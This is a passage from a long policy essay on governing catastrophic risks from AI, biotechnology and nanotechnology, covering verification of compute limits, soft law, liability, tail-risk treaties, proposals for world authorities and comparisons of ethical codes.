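The model does not cover the US-China incident channel, because the channel slows neither side down. Rivals who would refuse any limit on development can still benefit from avoiding an accidental war. Bessent similarly said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". This is encouraging for hotlines and exchanges of testing methods, but it is weak evidence about whether either country would accept a rule that slowed its development.

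### Checking an agreement

A rule that slowed AI development would need verification, because each side would suspect the other of cheating. Verification is harder for AI than it was for long-range missiles. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers partly because each could count the other's by satellite. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious use.

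An AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours and store almost anywhere. The chips that train a model to design medicines can also train one to attack computer networks, so an inspector who finds the chips learns little about their purpose. In 2001, American negotiators raised the same objection to inspecting biological laboratories. Better training methods also produce more capable models from the same number of chips, so a strict limit on chips may become loose in three years.

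Training is the easiest stage of a frontier model's development to check, because it needs so many advanced chips in so few places. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. The run then needs about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a building large enough to hold them and its power lines, and the few companies that make such chips know where they sent them.

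Inspectors could therefore count chips and check records of the largest training runs. They might do this without learning how good the resulting models were, which would reveal how close the race was.

A developer can get round such a system by renting computing power in another country, which is why the new American restrictions cover overseas data centres. Smugglers can also move chips without leaving a reliable record, and American investigators were looking into suspected smuggling to China in November 2026. China is also building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is many years behind, but if it succeeds, foreign manufacturers' sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips. Restrictions on chip sales may preserve an American lead now, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own industry, which could make a later agreement harder to check.

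The concentration of chips makes training easier to verify, but this advantage largely disappears once training is finished, because running or altering a copy of a model takes far fewer chips. An agreement on very large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than one on how armies use AI. The Shenzhen understanding is among the harder ones to verify, since satellite images cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or merely approved it.

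### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model, but some could still affect whether an agreement works. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that research on AI governance has focused too heavily on the United States, China and Europe. They discuss the global south, a loose term for mainly poorer and middle-income countries, in which they include Singapore.

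Their technical argument is that some AI development may take place in these countries. Some could host data centres that foreign developers rent, or build their own supercomputers. India had already built 18 supercomputers, four of which were on a list of the world's 500 most powerful. Some countries also supply workers who compare a model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. When companies publish their models openly, people in any country can adapt them, possibly in dangerous ways.

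The case for data centres is the most convincing. A government that hosts one could require its operator to identify customers and report very large training runs. This would help to close the gap in verification that rented computing power creates. The US government evidently thinks location matters, because its November rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries as well as China.

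India's supercomputers are weaker evidence, because a machine can rank among the world's top 500 and still be far too small to train a frontier model. Workers who rate models' answers have leverage only while developers need them and cannot easily hire elsewhere. A country that hosts a data centre likewise has less leverage if the owner can move to a more permissive neighbour, so a group of host countries with common rules would have more influence than one acting alone.

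Abungu and colleagues also expect these countries to matter when states negotiate international rules, as they have before. In climate talks, many argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. In patent disputes, they argued that public health should come before drug companies' rights. If they came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they might oppose any agreement that delayed it.

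China's governance initiative addresses this concern by promising all countries a share in AI's benefits. Like developing countries in the biological weapons talks, governments that host data centres may want something in return for letting inspectors in, such as cheaper access to AI models or computing power for their own researchers.

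## Proposed reforms and the obstacles each must overcome

An AI agreement that let rivals verify each other's compliance would need the consent of many governments. Most other proposed reforms are easier to adopt. A professional society can adopt a code of conduct at one meeting, and a president can change how agencies analyse risk by signing an order. Measures that are easy to adopt tend to be easy to ignore or reverse, though some designs are more resistant to this than others.

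### Codes, grant conditions and other soft law

Soft law needs only the consent of the people who write it and follow it. Sundaram argues that it is stronger than it looks, and her best evidence comes from community laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies. She found in interviews that many of these laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics, interview applicants, and have members work in pairs or groups so that others see what each person is doing. Members have a reason to watch one another, because one scandal could ruin their laboratory's reputation. In 2020 laboratory leaders and safety experts published a shared biosafety handbook.

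The code works because a member who breaks it can lose access to the equipment. Codes without such a penalty are weaker. In 2017 AI researchers agreed on 23 principles at a conference in Asilomar, but nobody loses anything by ignoring them. From 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made authors describe the wider effects of their work. The conference had leverage because researchers' careers depend on publication, but authors only had to discuss the effects, not avoid them.

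Sundaram also wants universities to teach science students about existential risk, and professional bodies to add it to codes that now deal mainly with matters such as plagiarism and consent. Hardly anyone would oppose this, so the obstacle is inattention rather than entrenched interests. But a doctoral student depends on her supervisor for money, equipment and a research topic, so an ethics course won't help her much if the supervisor doesn't care about the risks.

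Grant conditions have more force, as the American controls on genetic engineering showed, but their reach is limited because, as Sundaram notes, business and the military dominate research funding. For companies, Rhodes and Kemp suggest copying the UN Global Compact, under which more than 9,500 firms had promised to follow principles on human rights and the environment. Firms could easily join a similar compact on catastrophic risk and then neglect its principles.

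Soft law is therefore suited to preventing accidents among people who want to be seen as responsible. It does little to stop someone who intends harm, and Sundaram accepts that scientists have little freedom to govern themselves in a state that dictates the direction of their work.

### Making agencies count catastrophic risk

An American president can direct agencies to consider catastrophic risk without asking Congress. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes three ways to do it. The first is to amend Circular A-4, the White House guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of a new regulation. Because the circular covers only formal regulations, the second is to issue non-binding principles that would encourage each agency to keep a register of catastrophic risks in its field. The third is an executive order that would require relevant agencies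 to submit a yearly plan with experts' estimates of the risks and proposals for reducing them.

The yearly plan addresses a gap in Shulman and Thornley's argument for using cost-benefit analysis, because such analysis begins only after somebody has proposed a rule. Officials writing a plan would have to look for rules to propose. If they published it, members of Congress and journalists could ask why an agency had done nothing. Yet Phillips-Robins himself reports that an existing order requires agencies to hold yearly planning meetings and send their plans to the White House, with little practical effect, so a new plan could become equally routine.

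Some economists object that nobody can put a probability on an engineered pandemic or hostile AI, so cost-benefit analysis of these risks would be guesswork. Phillips-Robins replies, following Milton Friedman, that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and might avert a $1 trillion disaster. An agency that rejects the rule because of its cost acts as if the rule would cut the yearly chance of disaster by less than 1 in 20,000. The agency cannot avoid making a judgement, though it may judge badly. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to give written reasons as well as figures when the result depends on a tiny, uncertain chance of an enormous loss. He rejects the precautionary principle as a replacement, partly because cost-benefit analysis is too entrenched to dislodge.

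A president can reverse a reform that needed only a predecessor's signature. The Biden administration revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. Among other changes, it lowered the standard discount rate to 2 per cent, from the 3 and 7 per cent used in the old version. A benefit of $100 billion that arrives in 50 years is worth about $37 billion today at 2 per cent, but only $3.4 billion at 7 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his budget office to bring back the old version.

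Statutes are harder to undo, and in December 2022 Congress passed one, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, as part of the annual defence bill. It requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks periodically and to plan how to protect civilians if a catastrophe happens. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published an assessment for the government that covered AI, pandemics and four other hazards. The Act does not oblige anyone to reduce a risk, which probably made it easier to pass.

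### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without officials having to decide in advance what is safe. Its main weakness, as Wiener explained, is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance helps with medium-sized accidents. A laboratory that must insure itself pays a premium that rises with its risk, and the insurer may inspect it before offering cover. But Sundaram points out that even the richest insurers could not pay claims after human extinction, and says much the same of many lesser catastrophes.

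Nuclear power shows the limits of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, they all contribute. Together, these provide about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $190 billion, and the operator had survived only with state support. A global catastrophe could cost hundreds of times as much. The American industry accepted the scheme because Congress capped its liability in return, so the Act gives companies no reason to guard against damage above the cap.

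Gabriel Weil, who discussed AI liability on AXRP, has proposed making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the risk that nobody could insure. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such failures would cause a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would owe $10 million for the damage and $1 billion, a thousandth of $1 trillion, for the risk.

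In principle, judges could adopt this approach without a new statute. They would need a credible basis for the 1 in 1,000 figure, and experts would disagree about it. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and here they would be 100 times that harm. A legislature might impose a fixed charge on risky conduct instead, but recent legislation has moved the other way. California's SB 53 created no liability for harm caused by a model, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement.

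### Offices for future generations

Future people cannot vote, so several countries have created offices to represent them. These offices have differed mainly in whether they could delay other people's plans.

| Office | In operation | Strongest power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Replies to the government's report on the long term | Became permanent in 2000 |
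| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 to 2006 | Could demand information and time to comment on a bill, which could delay it | Parliament did not appoint a second commissioner and later abolished the post |
| Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008 to 2011 | Could investigate, go to court and order people to stop damaging the environment | Parliament merged the post into a general ombudsman's office with weaker powers |
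| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Public bodies must follow recommendations or justify a refusal | Still in operation |

The Finnish committee consists of 17 members of parliament. It studies technology and long-term trends but does not normally handle bills, so it does not threaten anyone's legislation. The Welsh commissioner reviews how public bodies consider the long term but cannot overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the road's cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the commissioner's opposition mattered.

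The two offices that could delay or stop things did not last, while the two that mainly advise have survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary was rewriting its whole constitution when it demoted its commissioner. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Some Israeli legislators complained that their commissioner interfered too much with their work, and the people he represented could not vote to keep him. Nathan and Hyams had this difficulty in mind when they asked how such a post would survive. A constitutional guarantee would help, but passing one takes far more support than passing an ordinary law.

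Rhodes and Kemp report that a campaign for a UN ombudsman for future generations failed at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. The General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it is not binding. Most existing bodies that represent future generations have concentrated on the environment, public services and planning, and none can license a virology laboratory or an AI model.

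### Treaties that tighten when warnings appear

Rhodes and Kemp describe tail-risk treaties as agreements that rapidly increase action when an early warning of catastrophic change appears. These treaties depend on governments being willing to promise expensive measures for when the danger is plain, even if they may refuse to take them today. For example, a treaty on pathogens might normally require only shared disease surveillance. If doctors found an engineered virus in patients in two countries, every party would have to halt a list of experiments within a week.

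The design makes it easier for governments that disagree about the danger to sign the same text. Those that consider the catastrophe very unlikely expect never to have to carry out the commitment, and those that consider it likely get the commitment they want. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a partial precedent. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and as the evidence grew they moved to a complete phase-out. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party.

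*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Once training a model took more than a set amount of computing, its developer would face audits of the model, its security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Where to set a computing threshold and how often to revise it are both open to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Somebody must also revise the threshold as training methods improve. One draft treaty has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so, while some researchers want a review every couple of months.

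Showing that a system is dangerous is harder still. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute conceding that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The researcher Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomised trial with novices. Others would make developers prove that a model is safe. If nobody can prove either safety or danger, the side with the burden of proof loses, so negotiators would fight hard over the clause that assigns it.

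They would also have to decide who declares that the warning sign has appeared. Suppose that five expert panels each have an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real warning and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, and that their errors are independent.

| Panels needed to trigger the treaty | Chance of acting on a real warning | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% |
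| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

A majority vote does far better than either extreme. But government representatives would not err independently, because those whose industries would have to stop share an incentive to conclude that there is no warning. Expert panels could reduce this problem if governments did not choose all the panel members. The World Health Organization already uses a version of this approach. Its director-general declares international health emergencies after consulting a committee of experts. The committee was divided over Covid-19 when it first met in January 2020, and the director-general declared the emergency a week later. States accept the arrangement partly because a declaration obliges them to do very little.

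A clear warning may not be enough, either. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players of a game like Barrett and Dannenberg's received a signal that narrowed the range in which the threshold might lie. Even then, groups did not pay enough to be safe wherever in that range it fell. The study suggests that uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold's value before people cooperate. Accepting a duty in advance could help by sparing governments from negotiating during the emergency, but they could still break their promises.

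Studying the worst cases beforehand makes it easier to choose good warning signs. *Climate Endgame*, an article on extreme outcomes of climate change, adds that such research can move the public, as the idea of nuclear winter did in 1983.

### Treaties with inspectors

The first plan to put a dangerous technology under international inspection failed within months. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a UN commission in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and could inspect anywhere. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

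The Soviet Union proposed the opposite, that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. It was secretly building its first bomb. Baruch's timetable would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still held the only atomic weapons, whereas the Soviet timetable would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviets, who tested a bomb in 1949.

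The Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded in much better conditions. Governments completed it in 1992, it took effect in 1997, and the last declared stockpiles were gone by July 2023. During the negotiations, armies with nuclear or modern conventional weapons placed little value on poison gas, and Iraq's attacks on Iranians and Kurds had recently reminded people of its horrors. The Soviet Union had also dropped its resistance to intrusive inspection in 1987.

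| Condition | Baruch Plan | Chemical Weapons Convention | A treaty limiting frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states give up | Very high | Low for the great powers | Very high |
| Order of steps | One side disarms last | Parties declare and destroy under common deadlines | Undecided, and the leader has more to lose |
| Can inspectors recognise a violation? | Probably, with access everywhere | Usually, through listed chemicals and known plants | For large training runs, but not for most uses |
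| Position of industry | Played little part | Chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections | Divided |
| Cost of staying outside | None | Restrictions on trade in listed chemicals | Could include restrictions on chips |

We cannot tell from two treaties which of these conditions are necessary. The low military value of gas probably mattered most, because governments can negotiate over timetables and secrecy once they are willing to give the weapon up. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention has gaps. Rhodes and Kemp note that it lets police use some toxic chemicals, and that governments disagree about which incapacitating agents this exemption covers.

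Drafters of AI treaties have borrowed from these and other precedents. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would impose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and takes some principles from the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships each power had to scrap.

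Warships were easy to count, and scrapping one removed it for good. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 AI models had already used more computing than the proposed ban would allow, and developers had published many of them. According to the draft, nobody could stop people from using the published copies, so it would prohibit large modifications to them instead. AI companies would have to stop making products like the ones they now sell, a much larger sacrifice than that of the chemical industry, which could keep selling nearly everything it produced.

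### The vulnerable world and the case for a world authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that civilisation may eventually need controls far stronger than any existing treaty. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted by Sundaram). Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far mostly by luck. People cannot uninvent a technology, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they will probably reach it. If each of the next 1,000 major inventions independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, there would be a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one.

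Nuclear bombs need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could build one at home from ordinary materials. A few murderous people could then destroy many cities. The danger would come from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have widely varying motives.

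Stopping a home-made bomb would require preventive policing, meaning surveillance good enough to catch people before they act. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 of them, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent would still miss eight. Even a country with perfect police would be exposed to bombs built elsewhere. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make every state carry out this surveillance and to stop states from using dangerous inventions. He also considers delaying dangerous technologies and changing people's motives. Sundaram stresses that Bostrom lists many drawbacks of surveillance and does not claim it would be desirable overall.

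The urn metaphor describes the problem well but is a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is. Inventors can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology before they create it, as the biologists who warned about mirror life tried to do. Inventions also affect one another's risks, since a better vaccine can make a later pathogen less dangerous. Universal surveillance makes sense only for a technology that individuals can use cheaply. As long as training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, governments could concentrate on a few developers.

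Even without the moral case against mass surveillance, the political obstacles would be immense. Every great power would have to accept an authority that could overrule it, and several won't even accept inspectors in their laboratories. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar case for a world authority in 1949, arguing that a scientific society could be stable only under a world government with a monopoly of military force. No great power gave up its army, even though atomic bombs had destroyed two cities four years earlier.

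A world authority might itself become a catastrophe. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) argues that a global sovereign with modern technology and a "crusading faith to save Mankind" would threaten humanity more than separate states do. People can try to flee a tyrannical state, and its neighbours can resist it, but a tyrannical world government would leave nowhere to flee and no other state to resist it. Lerner adds that a single authority encourages groupthink, that separate states act as backups for one another, and that national politicians answer to voters more clearly than international bodies do.

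Whether independent states are useful backups for one another depends on the danger. Suppose ten states each independently have a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a new threat. If one success is enough, as when any country's vaccine could save the rest, all ten fail only about once in ten million cases, whereas a single authority with the same judgement fails one time in five. But when any state's failure could cause a catastrophe, as with a leak from a careless laboratory, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is 89 per cent. National accountability is similarly limited, because ministers answer to their own voters and not to the foreigners their country's laboratories might infect.

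Lerner's warning about tyranny is a strong argument against an authority with its own police and army, but a much weaker one against a body with a single narrow task. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, cannot tax people, arrest them or make laws.

### Starting from the world as it is

Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, argue that most proposals start from a favoured system of governance and try to apply it to the world, when designers should first examine the world and then ask what system would suit it. Wilson's single treaty for three technologies is open to this criticism, because the technologies differ so much in who develops them, what they cost and how they can be inspected.

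Fisher and Sandberg describe both catastrophic risks and human societies as complex adaptive networks. In such a network, many parts respond to one another without central control, and a small change can spread suddenly through the whole. During Covid-19, for example, officials were part of the network they were trying to manage. Those who had sounded too confident lost public trust, and some people then refused masks or vaccines. Infections rose, governments imposed stricter rules, and the rules provoked protests.

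From this picture Fisher and Sandberg derive five conditions that any adequate system must meet:

- It recognises that certainty and full control are usually impossible.
- It can make decisions quickly and change them.
- It monitors events and acts on what it learns.
- It secures cooperation between individuals, groups and countries.
- It invests in resilience before prevention fails.

They know of no existing system that meets all five. They compare 14 approaches and prefer adaptive policies, which include plans for changing course as conditions change. A tail-risk treaty is one way to put such policies into law. They also warn that an indicator becomes less informative once it is a policy target. A cap on computing, for instance, would reward developers for getting more capable models from fewer operations, until the number of operations was a poor measure of the danger.

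Fisher and Sandberg's criticism applies partly to themselves, because they start from a favoured theory of networks and then look for approaches that fit it. They also score the 14 approaches using their own judgement. More importantly, their five conditions describe how well a system would work once it existed, not who would create it. They cite a rule that joint action tends to go only as far as its least enthusiastic participant allows, which fairly describes the talks on biological weapons. Yet they call it "dangerous in practice" to rely on strengthening existing institutions, although a new system would need the consent of the governments that control those institutions. They say trust, suitable leadership and organisations that connect different levels of government would aid the transition, but leave the details to a later paper.

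## Ethical guidelines for governing catastrophic risk

A system that met Fisher and Sandberg's five conditions would reduce risk effectively, but it could still be unethical, for example if it spied on every biologist or made the poorest countries bear most of the cost. Scientists and governments have written ethical codes for all three technologies, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about the principles behind them.

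### Six codes

The oldest code, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, deals with molecular manufacturing and came out of a workshop that Drexler and eleven others attended in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Version 4 consists of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. Under the guidelines, a molecular factory should contain no self-replicating machines. Anyone who does build such a machine should make it depend on something that nature doesn't supply, such as an exotic fuel. They should also encode its design so that any copying error destroys the information, which would stop the machine from evolving.

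These requirements are precise, but the scoring undermines them. The companies' list has eight items worth 5 points each, so a company that ignored the rule on evolution could still give itself 35 out of 40. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made it difficult to get the guidelines accepted.

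The European Commission's *Code of Conduct for Responsible Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies Research* (2009), first recommended in February 2008, mainly concerns nanomaterials. Under the code, funders should require a risk assessment with every proposal and should not pay for work that could violate fundamental ethical principles, such as making artificial viruses that might cause disease.

In 2010, Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda surveyed 304 experts about the European Commission's code (*Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct*, 2011). About 80 per cent agreed with its principles, but only about 20 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. Roughly half thought their government had adopted it, although only the Netherlands had formally done so. About half had not heard of the code before the survey, even though the researchers had chosen them for their role in the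 field. Experts who did not respond probably cared less about the code, so actual adoption may have been even lower.

In the life sciences, China and Pakistan proposed a voluntary code to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific academies, later developed it into the ten principles of *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021). They worked closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The partnership wants the convention's members to endorse the guidelines, but in August 2026 American delegates objected even to a mention of them.

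The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is more of a manual. According to BioVoice News' *WHO launches guide to safely unlock benefits of the life sciences*, it includes checklists, sets out six steps for putting the advice into practice and calls for money and technical help for poorer countries.

The two codes on AI have wide formal support. The signatories of the 2017 Asilomar principles included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. One principle is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, yet their companies have competed fiercely since. UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and have to report on how they carry it out. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and plans to leave again at the end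 of 2026.

| Code | Whom it addresses | A distinctive demand | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight guidelines (1999, later revised) | Researchers, companies and governments | No self-replicating machines except under approved conditions | Little, and users score themselves |
| European Commission code (2008) | EU member states, funders and researchers | No nanomaterials in food, toys or cosmetics until long-term safety studies exist | One government and about a fifth of surveyed experts' organisations by 2010 |
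| Tianjin guidelines (2021) | Scientists, institutions and governments | Weigh benefit against harm before publishing | Endorsed by the academies' network but not by the weapons convention |
| WHO framework (2022) | Governments and others who oversee the life sciences | Manage the risks of accidents and misuse together | Early trials |
| Asilomar AI principles (2017) | AI researchers and companies | Strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself | More than 1,000 AI researchers signed, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 |
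| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Member states | No use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | Adopted by all 193 members, and dozens have assessed how ready they are to apply it |

None of the six codes gives anyone the power to punish a violation. More than half of the experts in the nanotechnology survey wanted penalties, but a code with penalties would have been harder to adopt. Most of the codes also list their principles without ranking them. The Commission's code, for instance, recommends both precaution and "maximum creativity", and leaves researchers to decide what to do when the two conflict.

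### Precaution

Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he proposed a narrower principle with weaker and stronger versions.

Suppose a rule costs $1.2 billion a year and removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Under the weakest version of the precautionary principle, regulators must take that expected loss seriously even if the disaster seems remote, but the rule narrowly fails because it costs more than the loss it prevents. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose, and the rule could pass. The strongest version applies when nobody can estimate the probability. Regulators would then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, unless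 it cost too much or created comparable dangers.

Sunstein's principle, which compares the worst outcomes of each option, is hard to apply to bird flu research. The worst outcome of permitting the experiments is that an altered virus escapes, and the worst outcome of forbidding them is a natural pandemic that the research would have helped to stop. Either could kill tens of millions of people, so regulators have to judge which is more likely. The principle works best where the danger lies mostly on one side, as with mirror life, since few people would lose much by waiting.

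Baum and Wilson suggest that a treaty could require researchers to show that the chance of escape is acceptably small before they make a dangerous pathogen. Such a rule is reasonable for a few extreme experiments, but applying it broadly could halt useful work for a very long time. In 2009, researchers estimated that thorough safety tests of the nanomaterials then available in the United States would take decades.

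### Who should decide

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small community of researchers and donors has too much influence over which risks count and what to do about them. The field's main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp also criticise a "techno-utopian approach" that measures catastrophes by how much future value they destroy. On that view, a peaceful world that stopped developing new technology would be an existential catastrophe, a conclusion most people would probably find strange.

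Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and the wider public to judge proposals for reducing catastrophic risks. They argue that everyone shares the danger and that diverse groups make better decisions. They also expect ordinary people to reject extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion lives for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects.

Whether a majority vote leads to better decisions depends on how well informed the voters are. Suppose 101 citizens vote on whether an experiment is safe, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, which is better than a single expert who is right 75 per cent of the time. But if each citizen's chance is only 45 per cent, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time. And if a misleading news story fools most of them, their errors are no longer independent,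 and adding voters helps much less.

Good evidence and discussion can improve people's judgement, but they take time. France's citizens' convention on climate brought together 150 people and took about nine months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after classifying its hacking ability as Critical. No citizens' assembly could have considered the case in those two days, but a panel of experts might at least have asked for a delay.

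Experts are quicker but may have a stake in the answer, especially if they work for the company they are judging. It would be sensible for citizens to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and for independent experts to apply those limits to particular cases. A citizens' assembly might still set limits that most experts consider far too strict. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

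### Sharing the burden

In his 1999 book *Global Justice*, the philosopher Charles Jones argues that people's basic rights, including a right to subsistence, create duties across borders. This matters for technology controls because the same financial loss can be a much greater sacrifice for a poor country. Suppose two countries of 100 million people each give up a technology worth $10 billion a year. If average income is $60,000 in one and $1,500 in the other, the first loses about 0.2 per cent of its income and the second nearly 7 per cent.

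The technology may also meet more urgent needs in the poorer country. Baum and Wilson cite a survey in which genetically engineered crops raised yields by 6 to 30 per cent. A wealthy country can replace a lost harvest with imports more easily than one where many families live on what they grow. Rich countries also did most of the research that created the new dangers, and they can better afford safety measures.

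The case for exempting poorer countries is weaker, because a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory in a poor country would be as dangerous as any other, and the neighbours it reached first might also be poor. Compensating states for giving up dangerous projects may lead some to start such projects, or threaten to, in order to be paid.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others agreed not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Most states have kept their side of the bargain, but many complain that the nuclear powers have not. A new agreement would be fairer if the benefits arrived with the restrictions, for instance if a country gained guaranteed access to vaccines on the day it accepted inspections.

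### Emergency powers and surveillance

Governments can use the fear of catastrophe to justify almost any power. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets them suspend some rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Measures against catastrophic risks should therefore be proportionate to the danger and possible to end once it has passed.

Mass surveillance does badly on both counts. Bostrom's version of preventive policing would have everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack, and software identifies 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about eight million innocent people, so police would have to investigate roughly 1,000 people for each attacker they found.

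Cremer and Kemp use the phrase "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of responding to disasters by asserting their authority. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. Governments may have used more provisions where they were already coping badly, so the study does not prove that the provisions caused the deaths.

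The American record on surveillance is more direct evidence. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Some of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until they lapsed in 2020. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that the bulk collection of telephone records had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

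Defenders of surveillance can object that fixed expiry dates for police powers do not suit dangers that never end. If anyone could make a plague at home, people would still know how after the powers expired. The objection is serious, but no technology yet makes this possible, and controlling scarce equipment would intrude on far fewer people. Cremer and Kemp add that the armies, technology companies and powerful states that would run a surveillance system also create most of the dangerous technology. They could therefore use it to monitor lone biologists closely while missing the greater risk from their own work.

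### Openness

The European Commission's code encourages researchers to make their findings easy for everyone to find and understand. Open publication lets other scientists catch mistakes and develop defences, but nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public.

In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta described how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. David Evans, who led the work, argued that it could lead to a better vaccine and that governments needed to know smallpox could be remade. Critics objected that the article would help people who could not have worked out the method themselves. Evans had already told a WHO committee about the result in 2016, so governments could have learned of the danger without the full method being published.

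Secrecy makes it harder to hold officials to account. Cremer and Kemp argue that American nuclear secrecy did little to stop the spread of weapons but weakened democratic control over the armed forces. A citizens' assembly also struggles to hold officials to account if they won't tell it what the danger is. One remedy is to let a few independent people see everything and publish their conclusions, though the public then has to trust them.

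### People not yet born

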